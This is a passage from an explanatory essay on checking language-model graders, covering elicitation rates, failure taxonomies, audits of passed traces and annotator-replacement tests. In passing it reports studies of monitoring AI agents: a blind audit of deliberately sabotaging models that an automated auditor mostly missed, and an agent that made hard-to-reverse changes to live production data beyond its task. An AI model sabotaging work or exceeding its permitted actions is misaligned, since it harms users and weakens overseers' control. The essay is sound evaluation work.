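The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of traces that score 7 or more. The researcher supplies the description and the settings, then reads some sample traces to check that the scenarios test the right thing. Gupta and colleagues call this the most hands-on part of the process.

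They tested Bloom in two ways. In the first, they instructed Claude models to show ten unusual behaviours, such as flattery, and compared them with the same models without the instruction. Bloom distinguished the two for nine of the ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, but the researchers read the traces and found that the model without the instruction promoted itself about as often. This is good evidence that Bloom can detect a behaviour strong enough to show up across many conversations, if someone has specified the behaviour in advance.

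In the second test, the researchers hand-scored 40 traces covering 12 behaviours and compared their scores with those of 11 candidate graders. Claude Opus 4.1 agreed most closely with the human scores (Spearman correlation 0.86, against 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5).

Spearman correlation measures whether two sets of scores put the traces in the same order. It does not measure whether the scores are equal, and the elicitation rate depends on exactly that, because each trace has to fall on one side of 7 or the other. Suppose a person and a grader score the same ten traces, and the grader always gives two points more:

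| Trace | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Grader | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

The order is identical, so the correlation is 1. But the person scores two traces at 7 or more and the grader scores four that high, which doubles the elicitation rate from 20% to 40%.

The 0.86 correlation also comes from only 40 traces, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 0.73 to 0.93. The researchers picked traces from across the whole range of scores, which makes them easier to rank because the extremes are obvious. In a real test where most traces score between 1 and 4, the same grader's correlation could be much lower. The researchers also note that they had refined the grader's prompt around the mistakes of the two Claude models that ranked highest.

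A better check of the elicitation rate is to measure how often the person and the grader agree on which traces score 7 or higher. Gupta and colleagues did something close to this by sorting scores into low (1–3), medium (4–6) and high (7–10). Agreement was most consistent in the low and high groups, and the few large disagreements showed no systematic error. That is encouraging, but 40 traces is a small sample. If 13 of them were truly high and the grader caught every one, its real sensitivity could still be as low as 75%. There were also only three or four traces per behaviour, too few to show whether the grader detects sycophancy as well as blackmail.

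Even a perfect grader would measure a rate only for the scenarios Bloom had generated. For example, one of the odd behaviours was growing more upbeat during a conversation. The instructed model scored only about one point above the ordinary one on this behaviour when GPT-5 acted out the scenarios, but about six points above it when other models did.

Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable. When the researchers measured how much four Claude models favour themselves when judging, Sonnet 4.5 was the least biased under nearly every setting, though the order of the other three changed. Bloom's rates are therefore more useful for comparing models under the same settings than for estimating how often a behaviour occurs in real use.

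### Would a model miss anything important?

If models are to take over discovery, their reports must include the failures that matter, not just look like human ones. Earlier research on sorting text into themes gives some reason for doubt. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) finds that, across the published literature, models are consistently more reliable at applying a fixed list of categories than at working out the categories themselves. In *Text Annotation via Inductive Coding* (2025), six open models generally got better ratings than people for labelling easy sentences, but people did better on complex ones.

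Two comparisons from 2026 are more favourable to models. In *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) automated much the same procedure that Husain and Shankar teach. Separate models write the notes, group them and merge the groups into a running list. The process stops once two batches of traces in a row add almost nothing new.

The researchers ran this on traces that experts had already analysed, about 500 for each of three benchmarks. ALFWorld has household tasks in a text-based world, GAIA has questions that require research and tools, and WebShop simulates online shopping.

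| | ALFWorld | GAIA | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' failure modes that the model's list covered | 75% | 74% | 91% |
| Model's categories that the experts' list covered | 60% | 63% | 89% |
| Experts' explanations of single failures that the model's list covered | 82% | 58% | 88% |

On two of the benchmarks, the model's list left out about a quarter of the experts' failure modes, but it also had categories that the experts lacked. One of these, from GAIA, was that the system sometimes announced a change of plan and then carried on as before. The experts had sorted failures by stage, such as planning or action, and this one falls between the two. A grader decided which categories counted as covered, so the percentages depend on how loosely it matched them.

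Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, tested a model-made taxonomy on 117 traces that four software engineers had labelled using a hand-made one. Four models then labelled the same traces, once with each taxonomy. They agreed with the engineers on broad areas of failure more often with the model-made taxonomy (kappa 0.68) than with the hand-made one (0.52), even though the engineers had used the hand-made one themselves. This shows that the model-made taxonomy is easier for models to apply, but not that it is complete.

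The same paper gives a good reason to build a new list of failures for each system. Taxonomies made for six fields shared only 14% of their entries on average. Husain and Shankar also warn against ready-made lists. A model can produce a custom list much faster than a person can. Cemri and colleagues accept a list only after four models apply it consistently, but they note that consistency does not make the list correct.

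Neither comparison measures how many failures both sides missed. A model that finds 80% of the failures on the experts' list may have found less than 80% of all failures, because people and models tend to find the same easy ones.

Suppose the shop's chatbot has 40 failure modes, 20 obvious and 20 subtle. An expert finds 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones, or 20 in total. A model, working separately, has the same success rates and also finds 20. On average, the model's list will include 16.4 of the expert's 20, or 82%, even though the model has missed half of all the failure modes. The two lists combined would contain only about 24 of the 40.

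Running several models does not guarantee a reliable list of failures, because the models may share blind spots. Lu and colleagues found that different models produced similar lists from the same traces, but say this cannot rule out biases common to all the models. They advise treating the categories as hypotheses for people to review.

A stricter test is to plant failures, so that whoever runs the test knows what there is to find. Bloom's ten odd behaviours were planted, but Bloom had a description of each. The task is harder without a description. In Anthropic's blind audit of sabotaging models, the automated auditor working alone found only one of the three saboteurs.

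## The case for people continuing to read what the grader passes

A grader built to catch wrongful refund promises will pass a conversation in which the chatbot cancels the wrong order, because a pass means only that the grader found no wrongful refund promise. The shop could build another grader for wrong cancellations, but first someone has to discover that they happen, and nobody has an obvious reason to read the passed conversations that would show it.

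Zhang and colleagues therefore want human reading to remain the main evidence of whether a system is good, even once graders are running. Another reason to keep reading is that a rubric can fall behind what people want. *AlphaEval* (2026) tests AI agents on tasks from companies that use such agents in production, and it reports that several of these companies raised their standards as the agents improved during the evaluation. A grader with the old rubric would have kept passing work that those companies no longer accepted.

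### A release check that flagged nothing

Zhang and colleagues studied their own company's ordering agent, which takes food and drink orders in English and Mandarin for a coffee brand in Singapore. The agent searches the menu, fills a cart, answers questions and places the order once the customer confirms it. The customers were simulated, and a program generated the conversations from 34 types of scenario, such as a large group order or a cancellation. Most conversations ran for five to nine customer turns.

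A language-model grader scored each conversation, and a separate release check gave it a pass or a fail. To see what these had missed, an analyst read the conversations and tool calls in full and recorded a problem as a "pattern" only if it recurred. The study reports three batches:

| Batch | What the review found | What the automated system caught |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations 166–196 | 9 patterns | 2 patterns |
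| Conversations 166–265 | 23 defects and 7 new patterns | None |
| A new set of 160, after fixes | 85 confirmed issues and 14 new patterns | No count given |

The first two rows are inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues credit the release check with catching two patterns in the first batch, but the second batch includes the first batch's 31 conversations, and the check failed nothing in it. The two catches probably came from the grader's own log of low scores. The "one in five" in the study's title is based on this 2 of 9, which has a 95% confidence interval of 6% to 55%, and on a pooled estimate of 18% reported without counts.

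It is also unclear whether people or language models reviewed the third batch. Zhang and colleagues call the process "human-in-the-loop", but it had one reviewer for each type of scenario and a verifier "prompted" to refute their reports, which sounds like a set of language models. The reviewers raised 147 issues, of which the verifier confirmed 85 and refuted 22. If the reviewers were models, this batch is better evidence for letting models find failures than for having people read what the grader passes.

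### How the defects got lost

The release check did not use the grader's scores, so the grader could not have failed any conversation in the second batch, however bad that batch's result makes it look. The check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a hard-coded rule. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, it failed 121, all because the agent had not replied.

The rubric was also too narrow. It covered customer intent, brand voice and personalisation, but 15 of the 30 patterns fitted none of these. Eight were about keeping track of details such as what was in the cart. Three were about limits on the agent, such as waiting for the customer to confirm. Two were about recovering when a conversation went off course, and two were about safety, including allergies.

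In 125 of 220 conversations, the grader added an optional free-text note about a suspected bug. A keyword search classed 114 of the notes as describing a problem with the cart or confirming the order. The grader had filed 113 of those under brand voice, so anyone who looked only at the scores would have thought the agent needed a better tone.

The release check passed all 220 conversations. Its output could not be used to estimate the true failure rate, because the Rogan–Gladen correction, which adjusts a count for a grader's known errors, does not work when the grader flags nothing.

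### What the study shows about graders

The notes are good evidence that the grader often noticed cart and confirmation problems, and the design of the release check explains why this had no effect. The study does not show that graders cannot notice such problems.

Zhang and colleagues argue that a grader focused on the latest reply will miss failures that develop over several turns. In one of their examples, a customer asks what is in the cart, mentions a dairy allergy and tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. To recognise the danger, the grader has to compare the allergy with items that came up earlier. They rate the grader's ability to catch failures of this general type from "low" to "≈none". However, they give no counts for these ratings, and the 114 notes suggest the opposite.

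A fairer test would count how many of the defects people found had a matching note from the grader, but the study doesn't report that number. Zhang and colleagues suggest another test, which they have not yet run. They would add the missing categories to the rubric and regrade a batch that people have labelled. They expect this to put more failures under the right heading but not to catch many more of the ones that span several turns.

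The notes may also be less accurate than they look. The grader wrote one for 57% of conversations, while the two annotators who labelled a sample of 80 found defects in 19% and 11%. Unless both annotators missed most of the defects, many of the notes were false alarms. If every note had counted as a failure, the check would have gone from flagging nothing to flagging more than half of the conversations.

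The numbers come from one agent, one grader and one rubric, and a single analyst identified the 23 defects by reading. The program that generated the conversations also favoured complicated orders, where Zhang and colleagues expect the grader to do worst. Other systems will have different rates. The more general result is that reading turned up recurring problems that the rubric had no category for, and connecting the grader to the release check more effectively would not have added those categories.

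### Auditing the passed traces

The shop can check the traces its grader passed by drawing a random sample and having a person read each sampled trace for anything wrong, whether or not a rubric covers it. If the reader finds a failure that the rubric already names, the grader needs to be improved. If the failure is new, the shop adds it to the taxonomy.

A sample with no failures still helps limit the plausible failure rate. Finding a failure that occurs in a share *p* of traces takes about 3/p of them. Conversely, if *n* random passed traces contain no failures, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the share with a failure is about 3/n. This rule of three works well for samples of more than about 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons when some were reporting no deaths or complications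 from keyhole operations. A surgeon with no deaths in 30 operations could still have a true death rate of 10%.

The shop's grader passes 9,125 conversations a week. At five minutes each, clean samples of different sizes would give these limits:

| Passed traces read, all clean | Upper limit on the share with a failure | Most failures likely among 9,125 | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 274 | 8 hours |
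| 300 | 1% | 91 | 25 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 27 | 83 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9 | 250 hours |

The limit assumes that the reader spots every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking how thorough the detection was before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. If the shop's reader notices only half of the failures, the limit after 300 apparently clean traces is 2% instead of 1%.

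A low limit also doesn't mean that the grader catches most failures. If it correctly flags 400 wrongful promises and misses at most 91, its sensitivity is at least 81%. But if it correctly flags only 20 cases of a rarer failure and again misses at most 91, its sensitivity could be as low as 18%.

Lawyers have dealt with this problem for years. In US lawsuits, each side has to hand over relevant documents, and software often helps decide which ones a lawyer reads. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, define "elusion" as the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant. The law firm Sidley describes a patent case over a neck-worn fan in which an order required the plaintiff to test for elusion by reading a random sample of the documents that the search terms had missed or that the plaintiff had judged irrelevant.

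*There is no one size fits all sample size*, from ACEDS, an association of specialists in electronic legal documents, gives an example in which reviewers read a sample of 1,078 documents that a search discarded and find three relevant ones. The full discard pile could then hold between 60 and 810 relevant documents, which puts the search's sensitivity between 83% and 99%.

ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* warns that sampling only what a search discards can make the search look better than it is. If the shop treated all 875 of its grader's flags as real failures, then with 100 misses the grader would seem to catch 875 of 975 failures, or 90%, when its true sensitivity is 80%. People therefore need to read some flagged traces as well.

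Repeating an audit until it gives the desired answer is another mistake. Lewis and colleagues analyse a common practice in which a legal team re-estimates its results after every batch and stops the first time the estimate reaches the target. On average, the true result then falls short of the target. The same can happen when a team audits a grader. If 1% of passed traces contain a failure, a random sample of 300 has about a 5% chance of containing none. If the team draws ten such samples, adjusting the grader before each one without improving it, it has about a 40% chance of getting at least one sample with no failures.

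Such audits are still rare in AI research, and the existing ones are small. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, searched 777,453 conversations for users who abused or tried to coerce a chatbot, using a list of word patterns and a moderation classifier. Together these flagged about 5% of user messages. One of the researchers then read 29 messages that neither had flagged and found that four (14%) should have been, with a confidence interval of roughly 6% to 31%.

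If even the low end of that interval held for all the unflagged messages, there would be about as many missed failures as flagged messages. It may not hold, because the 29 messages came from one part of the data and were not a random sample. Neither detector was a language-model grader, so the result is little evidence of how many failures a modern grader would miss. It does show that unflagged messages can contain many failures even when failures are only a small share of them.

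### What the reading costs

The main objection to this is that it takes up experts' time indefinitely. An audit covers the chatbot, the customers and the grader only as they were when someone drew the sample, so the shop has to keep repeating it. Reading every conversation is impractical because 10,000 a week would take about 21 people working full time. The review that Zhang and colleagues call exhaustive covered batches of test conversations, not everything the agent handled.

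Randomly auditing 300 passed traces every four weeks takes a little over six hours a week, compared with about 40 for checking the strict grader's false alarms. Husain and Shankar already ask for at least 100 fresh traces every two to four weeks, so the disagreement is mostly about how much to read and how far to trust the grader between audits. The shop might accept a 1% limit on missed refund promises, but an agent that handles allergies might need a limit of 0.1%. Each audit would then take 250 hours of reading, which is hard to justify for anything less serious.

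Some failures need a person to find them only the first time. *Layer-Isolated Evaluation* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a fix meant to stop an ordering agent from placing orders that customers had not confirmed. After the fix, the agent also failed to place confirmed orders in about half of the test conversations from that period. The grader's overall results barely changed, and only human review caught the problem.

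Ordinary code could have caught it by checking that an order follows each valid confirmation. The company's suite runs 225 tests of this kind in 2.4 seconds, but it had none for this part of the agent. When the researchers reintroduced two old bugs, none of their tests failed, because nobody had written one for either behaviour. Such tests save people from having to look for the same failure again, but someone still has to find it first.

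The shop can also use a small pilot audit to direct its readers to where they are most likely to find errors. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) examined how labelling errors by Qwen, a language model, distorted a statistical result. A pilot audit of 350 LinkedIn records attributed about 91% of the distortion to misses, so the next round of checks needed to focus on the unflagged records. With an extra rule about location, the share fell to 51%, and both flagged and unflagged records needed checking. Small pilots can mislead, though. In a simulation where misses caused only 12% of the distortion, a pilot of 400 records gave an estimate of 45%.

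*A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) recommends concentrating human checks on what a grader is known to miss. The researchers added defects such as noise and dead air to recordings of voice assistants. In response to the same defects, the model lowered its ratings for the speech's rhythm and fidelity but not its clarity, while human raters lowered theirs for clarity but not for rhythm or fidelity. Part of the audit still has to be random, as with Husain and Shankar's targeted sampling.

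A company also can't assume that a grader that outperforms its reviewers will keep doing so. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) compares both with the same audited labels on live conversations. Which did better depended on the quality being judged and changed over time. In the one agent and region tracked continuously, the reviewers and the grader both improved during the audits, though this doesn't prove that the audits were the cause. The paper recommends keeping the reviewers, the grader and the audit, because without the audit a company couldn't tell when the reviewers or the grader got worse.

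## Which grading tasks language models do reliably

A team has to choose which failures to give to graders before an audit can show how they perform on its system. Published tests can guide that choice. Graders catch more than 80% of errors in one test and fewer than half in another. Much of the difference comes from the task: whether the grader can check the answer against something, whether it can see the evidence, how narrow the question is, and how common the failure is.

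### Checking an answer against a source

A chatbot that answers from a company's documents sometimes contradicts them. In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) tested whether graders notice these contradictions. They took questions with source passages and had a model change one fact wherever it appeared. In passages about basketball attendance, for example, a 48% rise became a 35% rise. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered the questions from the altered passages. The same three models then graded every answer against the original passages, without knowing which fact had changed.

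On the 275 questions that passed all the quality checks, the graders caught 78% to 91% of the planted errors, depending on which model wrote the answer and which graded it. When a grader flagged an error, it cited an altered passage at least 94% of the time, so a person checking the flag would usually know where to look. On average, the models caught errors in their own answers about as often as the other two models did.

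These are close to ideal conditions for a grader, because each question has a definite answer and the grader's prompt contains the passages needed to answer it. The shop's grader for wrongful refund promises can work under similar conditions if its prompt includes the refund policy and the order date. Without the date, no grader could tell whether the order was outside the 30-day window.

### False alarms that were real errors

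The same study shows that incomplete labels can make a good grader look worse than it is. The labels recorded only whether an answer repeated the planted error, but the graders were told to flag any factual error. Judged by the labels, between 6% and 22% of their flags were false alarms. A person reviewed 25 of these flags and confirmed none as false alarms. The grader had caught a real error of another kind in 22 cases, the label was wrong in two, and one case was unclear.

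One question was about how recent changes by the SEC, the US markets regulator, had affected lease reporting. The answer avoided the planted claim but credited the SEC with an accounting rule that the source attributes to a different body. Grok correctly flagged the answer, but the flag counted as a mistake because it didn't match the label.

The review was small, and Selvam and Ghosh picked the cases to cover different kinds of answer, so it does not give a false-alarm rate for the whole study. But the same mismatch could easily happen at the shop. Suppose the expert labels conversations for wrongful refund promises, while the grader is prompted to flag any mistake about refunds. If the chatbot quotes the wrong return deadline without promising anything, the grader will flag the conversation and the expert will label it sound. The shop would then underestimate the grader's specificity and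 might spend a week fixing a prompt that was working.

Conversely, a grader seems to miss failures when it checks for a narrower set of them than the expert does. If the expert marks every bad conversation and the grader checks only for refund promises, a rude reply counts as a miss.

The shop can avoid both problems by giving the expert and the grader the same question. Before changing the prompt, it should also have someone sort a sample of the disagreements into grader mistakes, label mistakes, and real errors that the label did not cover. Errors of the last kind may be new failures that belong on the list of failure modes.

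### Finding the evidence in a long trace

Grading becomes harder when the relevant evidence is a few lines in a long trace. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, tested this with research agents, which search for information over many steps and then write a report. They had a model plant one failure in a single step or passage of an existing trace or report. Two people checked that the failure was there and that the original did not have it.

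Fourteen graders then scored the original and the altered version separately. A grader succeeded only if it gave the original a higher score. The table shows the results for three of the strongest graders.

| Where the failure was | Pairs | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning steps | 140 | 37% | 26% | 46% |
| Tool use: structure | 11 | 91% | 64% | 36% |
| Tool use: faithfulness | 67 | 55% | 60% | 28% |
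| Tool use: groundedness | 54 | 37% | 46% | 24% |
| Final report | 200 | 38% | 48% | 47% |

GPT-5.4 detected 10 of the 11 structural failures in tool use but only 20 of the 54 groundedness failures, which require checking a step against the evidence. Eleven cases are too few for a precise rate, though Claude Opus 4.7 showed a similar gap. Graders did not consistently do better when they read the final report instead of the process. The best result was 55% for tool use, 48% for reports and 46% for reasoning.

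Ties count as misses, so a percentage below 50% does not mean that a grader did worse than guessing. A grader that gave both versions the same score every time would get 0%, and Qwen3-32B did get 0% on reasoning. A grader may also notice one bad step in a long trace and decide that it does not change the overall score. The results are therefore a reason not to rely on overall scores to reveal single failures, but they are weaker evidence about a grader that answers one yes-or-no question.

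When GPT-5.4 used a rubric to judge single steps instead of the whole trace, its success rate rose from 37% to 56%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 24% to 55%. Part of this gain may come from the setup, which gave the grader the altered step to judge. In ordinary use nobody knows which step is bad, so the grader has to judge all of them, and each judgement adds a chance of a false alarm. Grading the whole trace worked better for some failures, such as drifting off topic, that are hard to see in any single step.

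Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) includes newer versions of some of these models. Apollo had 16 models grade 2,904 traces of agents writing software. It planted five kinds of failure in real sessions, told the grader which kind to look for, and had it score the severity from 1 to 10.

The best grader, Claude Opus 4.8, ranked the traces much as the reference scores did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90. Nearly every grader did better on unwanted deletions than on other failures, and most did worst on failures to follow instructions. This is probably because a deletion is a visible command, while to catch an ignored instruction the grader has to find what the user asked for, notice any later correction, and compare both with what the agent did. Defects that span several turns of a conversation pose the same difficulty.

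Apollo's reference scores came from other language models, which were told what failure the researchers had planted. The researchers agreed with 99 of the 100 scores they checked by hand, but a grader could still match the reference scores partly because it shares those models' biases. Severity scores also do not measure what share of failures a grader would catch.

### Narrow questions and matters of degree

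Apollo Research gives two examples of how graders can identify the same facts but reach different verdicts. In the first, a user asked an agent to fix a bug and write tests, and the agent also ran a full production pipeline, which made hard-to-reverse changes to live data. The reference severity was 8. Sonnet 4.6 identified the violation but scored it 2 because the fix worked and nothing broke. Opus 4.8 scored it 5 and GPT-5.5 7.

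In the second example, an agent saved a website token in a configuration file and correctly noted that tokens of this type are meant to be public. The reference severity was 2, but GPT-5.5 scored the trace 7. If the company investigated every trace that scored 7 or more, using GPT-5.5 would lead it to investigate both the production incident and the harmless token. Using Opus 4.8, it would miss the production incident.

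Apollo prefers severity scores because each user can choose the threshold for an alert. These scores are useful for deciding which traces to read first. For counting failures, it is safer to ask the model a narrower question, such as whether the agent changed production data without permission. People can then decide how serious the confirmed cases are.

*From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (Porbeck, Adriano and Giese, 2026) compared language-model graders with people on four pass-or-fail criteria. Twelve people, mostly computer science graduate students, and three inexpensive models (gpt-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok-4.1-fast) judged the same 24 explanations of why a program had failed. The table gives averages for the three models, and its last column shows how often a grader that passed everything would have agreed with people.

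| Criterion | People passed | Graders passed | Agreement | Agreement if everything passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the problem | 91% | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Explains the causes clearly | 78% | 93% | 74% | 78% |
| Gives usable next steps | 90% | 96% | 88% | 90% |
| Is brief enough | 58% | 90% | 58% | 58% |

The last column undermines Porbeck and colleagues' conclusion that the graders can reliably replace people on the first three criteria. On average, the graders did no better than one that passed everything, and Grok did pass every explanation on next steps. The published rates imply kappas between about −0.02 and 0.16 across all graders and criteria, which is little or no better than chance. Porbeck and colleagues also conclude that the graders need calibration on brevity.

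The figures for how evenly the votes split imply that at least half the people passed each explanation on each of the first three criteria. The study therefore could not test whether the graders would catch an explanation that most people rejected on those criteria.

Another part of the study gives better evidence that the scores reflect the quality of the explanations. DeepSeek wrote and scored explanations of 12 bugs, then used them to write fixes. When it based its explanations on three kinds of debugging information, fixes that used the top-scoring quarter of explanations passed the test 89% of the time, compared with 34% for the bottom quarter and 50% for fixes written without an explanation. But easy bugs could lead to both better explanations and better fixes, so the scores may partly reflect how hard each bug was.

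Brevity is a poor criterion for human graders too. They rated it the hardest of the four criteria to judge, and they never all agreed on any explanation. If the shop wants its chatbot to give short replies, it can set a word limit and check it with ordinary code.

### Applying an expert's rubric

Some tasks need a quality score that no single fact can settle. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, tested five ways of getting a model to score open-ended work with a rubric, including argumentative essays, biology answers and responses to harmful requests. Experts had already graded all of the work, so the researchers could measure how far the models' scores were from the experts'.

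The simplest method, which used a single rubric, gave the largest and most consistent improvement, reducing the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with the baseline graders. Breaking the rubric into smaller criteria and having software optimise the prompt both did worse.

This need not contradict Husain and Shankar's advice to build a separate grader for each failure mode. The RAND researchers wanted one score for each piece of work, while Husain and Shankar want to know which failure occurred so that a team can fix it. A single rubric may produce better essay grades and still be a poor way to count wrongful refund promises.

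Dev and colleagues also compared GPT-4.1 with a small group of non-experts on the essays and biology answers. The model's scores were as close to the experts' scores as the non-experts' were, and sometimes closer, at less than a thousandth of the cost. GPT-4.1 is an older model, so current graders may do better. The comparison supports using a model grader where a company would otherwise pay non-experts to apply an expert's rubric, but it doesn't support replacing the expert. The researchers advise checking a grader against domain experts before using it.

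### When most outputs are good

As AI systems improve, bad outputs become rarer, and finding them becomes a different task from scoring a mixed batch. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested panels of models and crowdworkers on finding poor texts in *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs*. The task was difficult for both, though the models did better overall. Panels of cheap models agreed less with the developers' own judgements than panels of the strongest models did. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the study is weak evidence about how well current graders would do.

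In Jain and colleagues' study of student programs, most graders from the same period similarly missed most of the invalid feedback.

Planting failures in a test supplies enough bad examples, but it makes a grader's flags look more trustworthy than they would be in practice, because the share of flags that are correct falls as failures become rarer. More than half the gradings in Selvam and Ghosh's main analysis were of answers with the planted error. If 98% of a grader's flags are correct when half the traces contain the failure, only about 30% would be correct when 1% of traces contain it.

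### Testing whether a grader can replace a person

No agreement rate is high enough for every task, because people also disagree with one another. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose comparing the grader with each person in a group, using the rest of the group as the standard. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe all label conversations for the shop. The test then works as follows:

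1. All three label the same random sample of 50 to 100 conversations, and so does the grader.
2. The evaluator sets Ana's labels aside. For each conversation, the evaluator calculates what share of the other two people agree with Ana and what share agree with the grader.
3. The evaluator calculates how often the grader does at least as well as Ana, and how often Ana does at least as well as the grader. Ties count for both.
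4. A statistical test checks whether the grader's figure is significantly higher than Ana's figure minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects how much cheaper the grader is. The suggested values are 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
5. The evaluator repeats steps 2 to 4 for Ben and Chloe, with a correction for running several tests at once.
6. The grader passes if it beats at least half of the people by this standard.

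For example, suppose that in 100 conversations Ana and the grader tie on 85, Ana does better on ten and the grader does better on five. Ana's figure is 95% and the grader's is 90%, a gap of 0.05. The test statistic is:

t = (gap − ε) / (s / √n)

Here n is the number of conversations. Each conversation scores 1 if Ana does better, −1 if the grader does better and 0 for a tie, and s is the standard deviation of these scores, about 0.39. With ε = 0.2, t is about −3.9, so the grader beats Ana comfortably. With ε = 0.1, t is about −1.3 and the grader does not beat her.

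With the larger allowance, the grader wins even though Ana did better twice as often. So a pass means the grader is good enough given what it saves, which is a weaker claim than saying it is as good as Ana. The suggested allowance is also largest for experts, whose labels are usually the most reliable.

### Rare failures can defeat the test

The basic test has a serious weakness for counting failures, because a grader can pass it without catching any. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe agree on every label, and five of the 100 conversations contain a wrongful refund promise. A grader that marks every conversation as acceptable ties with each of them on 95 conversations and loses on five. The gap is again 0.05, but the results vary less, so t is about −2.3 even with ε = 0.1, and the grader passes the test.

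Calderon and colleagues found a real example of this in a set of summaries where people had given the top score for consistency 89% of the time. Mistral-v3, a small model that also gave mostly top scores, passed the test. The stronger models gave the top score only about 30% of the time and matched people much less well. The researchers offer a version of the test that adjusts for uneven labels, and the shop should use that version or a test that corrects for chance agreement.

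*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer test that does correct for chance. The evaluator draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the grader's label, and measures how much agreement changes, then repeats this on many random resamples of the data. The grader passes if the results show that replacing a person increases disagreement by less than 10%. For example, if people's agreement were 0.60, agreement with the grader included would have to stay above 0.56. The always-pass grader in the example above would fail because it would reduce agreement from 1 to about 0.48.

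The newer test also works when different people label different items, as often happens with crowdworkers. If a grader was good enough to pass, about 100 items were usually enough to show it.

### What the tests have found

Calderon and colleagues ran their test on ten datasets with six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, which newer models have since replaced. At least one model passed on nine of the datasets, but results could differ between questions. On images of skin lesions, all the models tested passed on questions about colour but did poorly on questions about shape, such as whether a lesion was asymmetrical. A grader that passes on one criterion therefore still needs to be tested on the others.

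Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6, on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt, 35% of the 201 pairings of model and dataset passed. With the prompt that worked best for each model, 47% passed, though choosing the prompt after seeing the results somewhat inflates this figure.

Whether a model passed depended more on the dataset than on the model or the prompt. With the standard prompt, every model passed when judging sentiment in restaurant reviews, and none passed on a dataset about loneliness. Models can fail even at tasks where people agree strongly. Agreement on the loneliness labels was 0.90 among people, but it fell to 0.61 when even the best model replaced one of them.

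For one image dataset, the researchers could also check the graders against known correct answers. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

### What a pass does not justify

A grader can pass the test while making the same mistakes as the people it is compared with, and a pass means little when those people barely agree with each other. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a grader that answered at random could pass when human agreement was below 0.1, so they recommend the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. Some of the passes they report come from datasets below that level.

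It can also hide a poor fit with some annotators. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed against the whole group of annotators. When the researchers tested each of 13 demographic groups separately, only one model still passed, and the other three failed among Latinx annotators.

The choice of people matters even more when there is only one expert, which Husain and Shankar often recommend. In that case, Calderon and colleagues suggest recruiting non-experts and testing whether the grader agrees with the expert more than the non-experts do. A grader could pass that test and still be much worse than the expert, especially if the non-experts were careless.

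Neither test measures the grader's sensitivity or specificity, and the shop needs both before it can trust a count. A pass applies only to the question and the kinds of conversation in the sample, so it is no reason to stop looking for failures that the shop's labels do not cover.

### Which human check each task needs

The checks in this table follow from the results above. They assume that the team has already found the failure and defined it.

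| Task | What the evidence says | Human check |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing an answer with supplied passages | Graders caught 78–91% of planted errors, and most of the false alarms that a person reviewed were real errors | Read a sample of disagreements and make sure the label and the grader's question match |
| Spotting a visible action, such as a deletion | Among the easiest tasks, though the evidence comes from planted failures | Check some flagged and some passed traces, and use ordinary code where a fixed rule is enough |
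| Checking the reasoning and evidence in a long trace | Overall scores often did not change when a trace contained a planted failure, and judging single steps worked better | Trace the claims in a random sample back to their sources |
| Checking whether an agent followed instructions | The hardest of five coding-agent failures for most of 16 models | Read whole traces, including the user's later corrections |
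| Scoring severity | The best graders ranked traces well but could differ by several points on a single case | Set the alert threshold by hand and review cases near it |
| Scoring work with an expert's rubric | GPT-4.1, an older model, did about as well as a small group of non-experts | Have an expert grade a sample |
| Judging a vague quality, such as brevity | Graders passed 90% of explanations and people passed 58% | Replace it with a measurable limit, or have several people label a sample and agree on a definition |
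| Finding rare poor outputs | Difficult for both crowdworkers and models from 2025 or earlier | Test the grader on enough real failures and audit the traces it passes |

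## Whether subjective failures need human experts

A failure is subjective when competent people have to judge whether something is wrong, as they do with tone, good design and much professional advice. For example, a shop can check a chatbot's refund promise against its return policy, but no document settles whether the chatbot was cold to a customer returning a gift for a parent who has just died. Subjective failures can still be serious, and people may agree about them nearly every time.

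A team might want an expert's judgement for three reasons:

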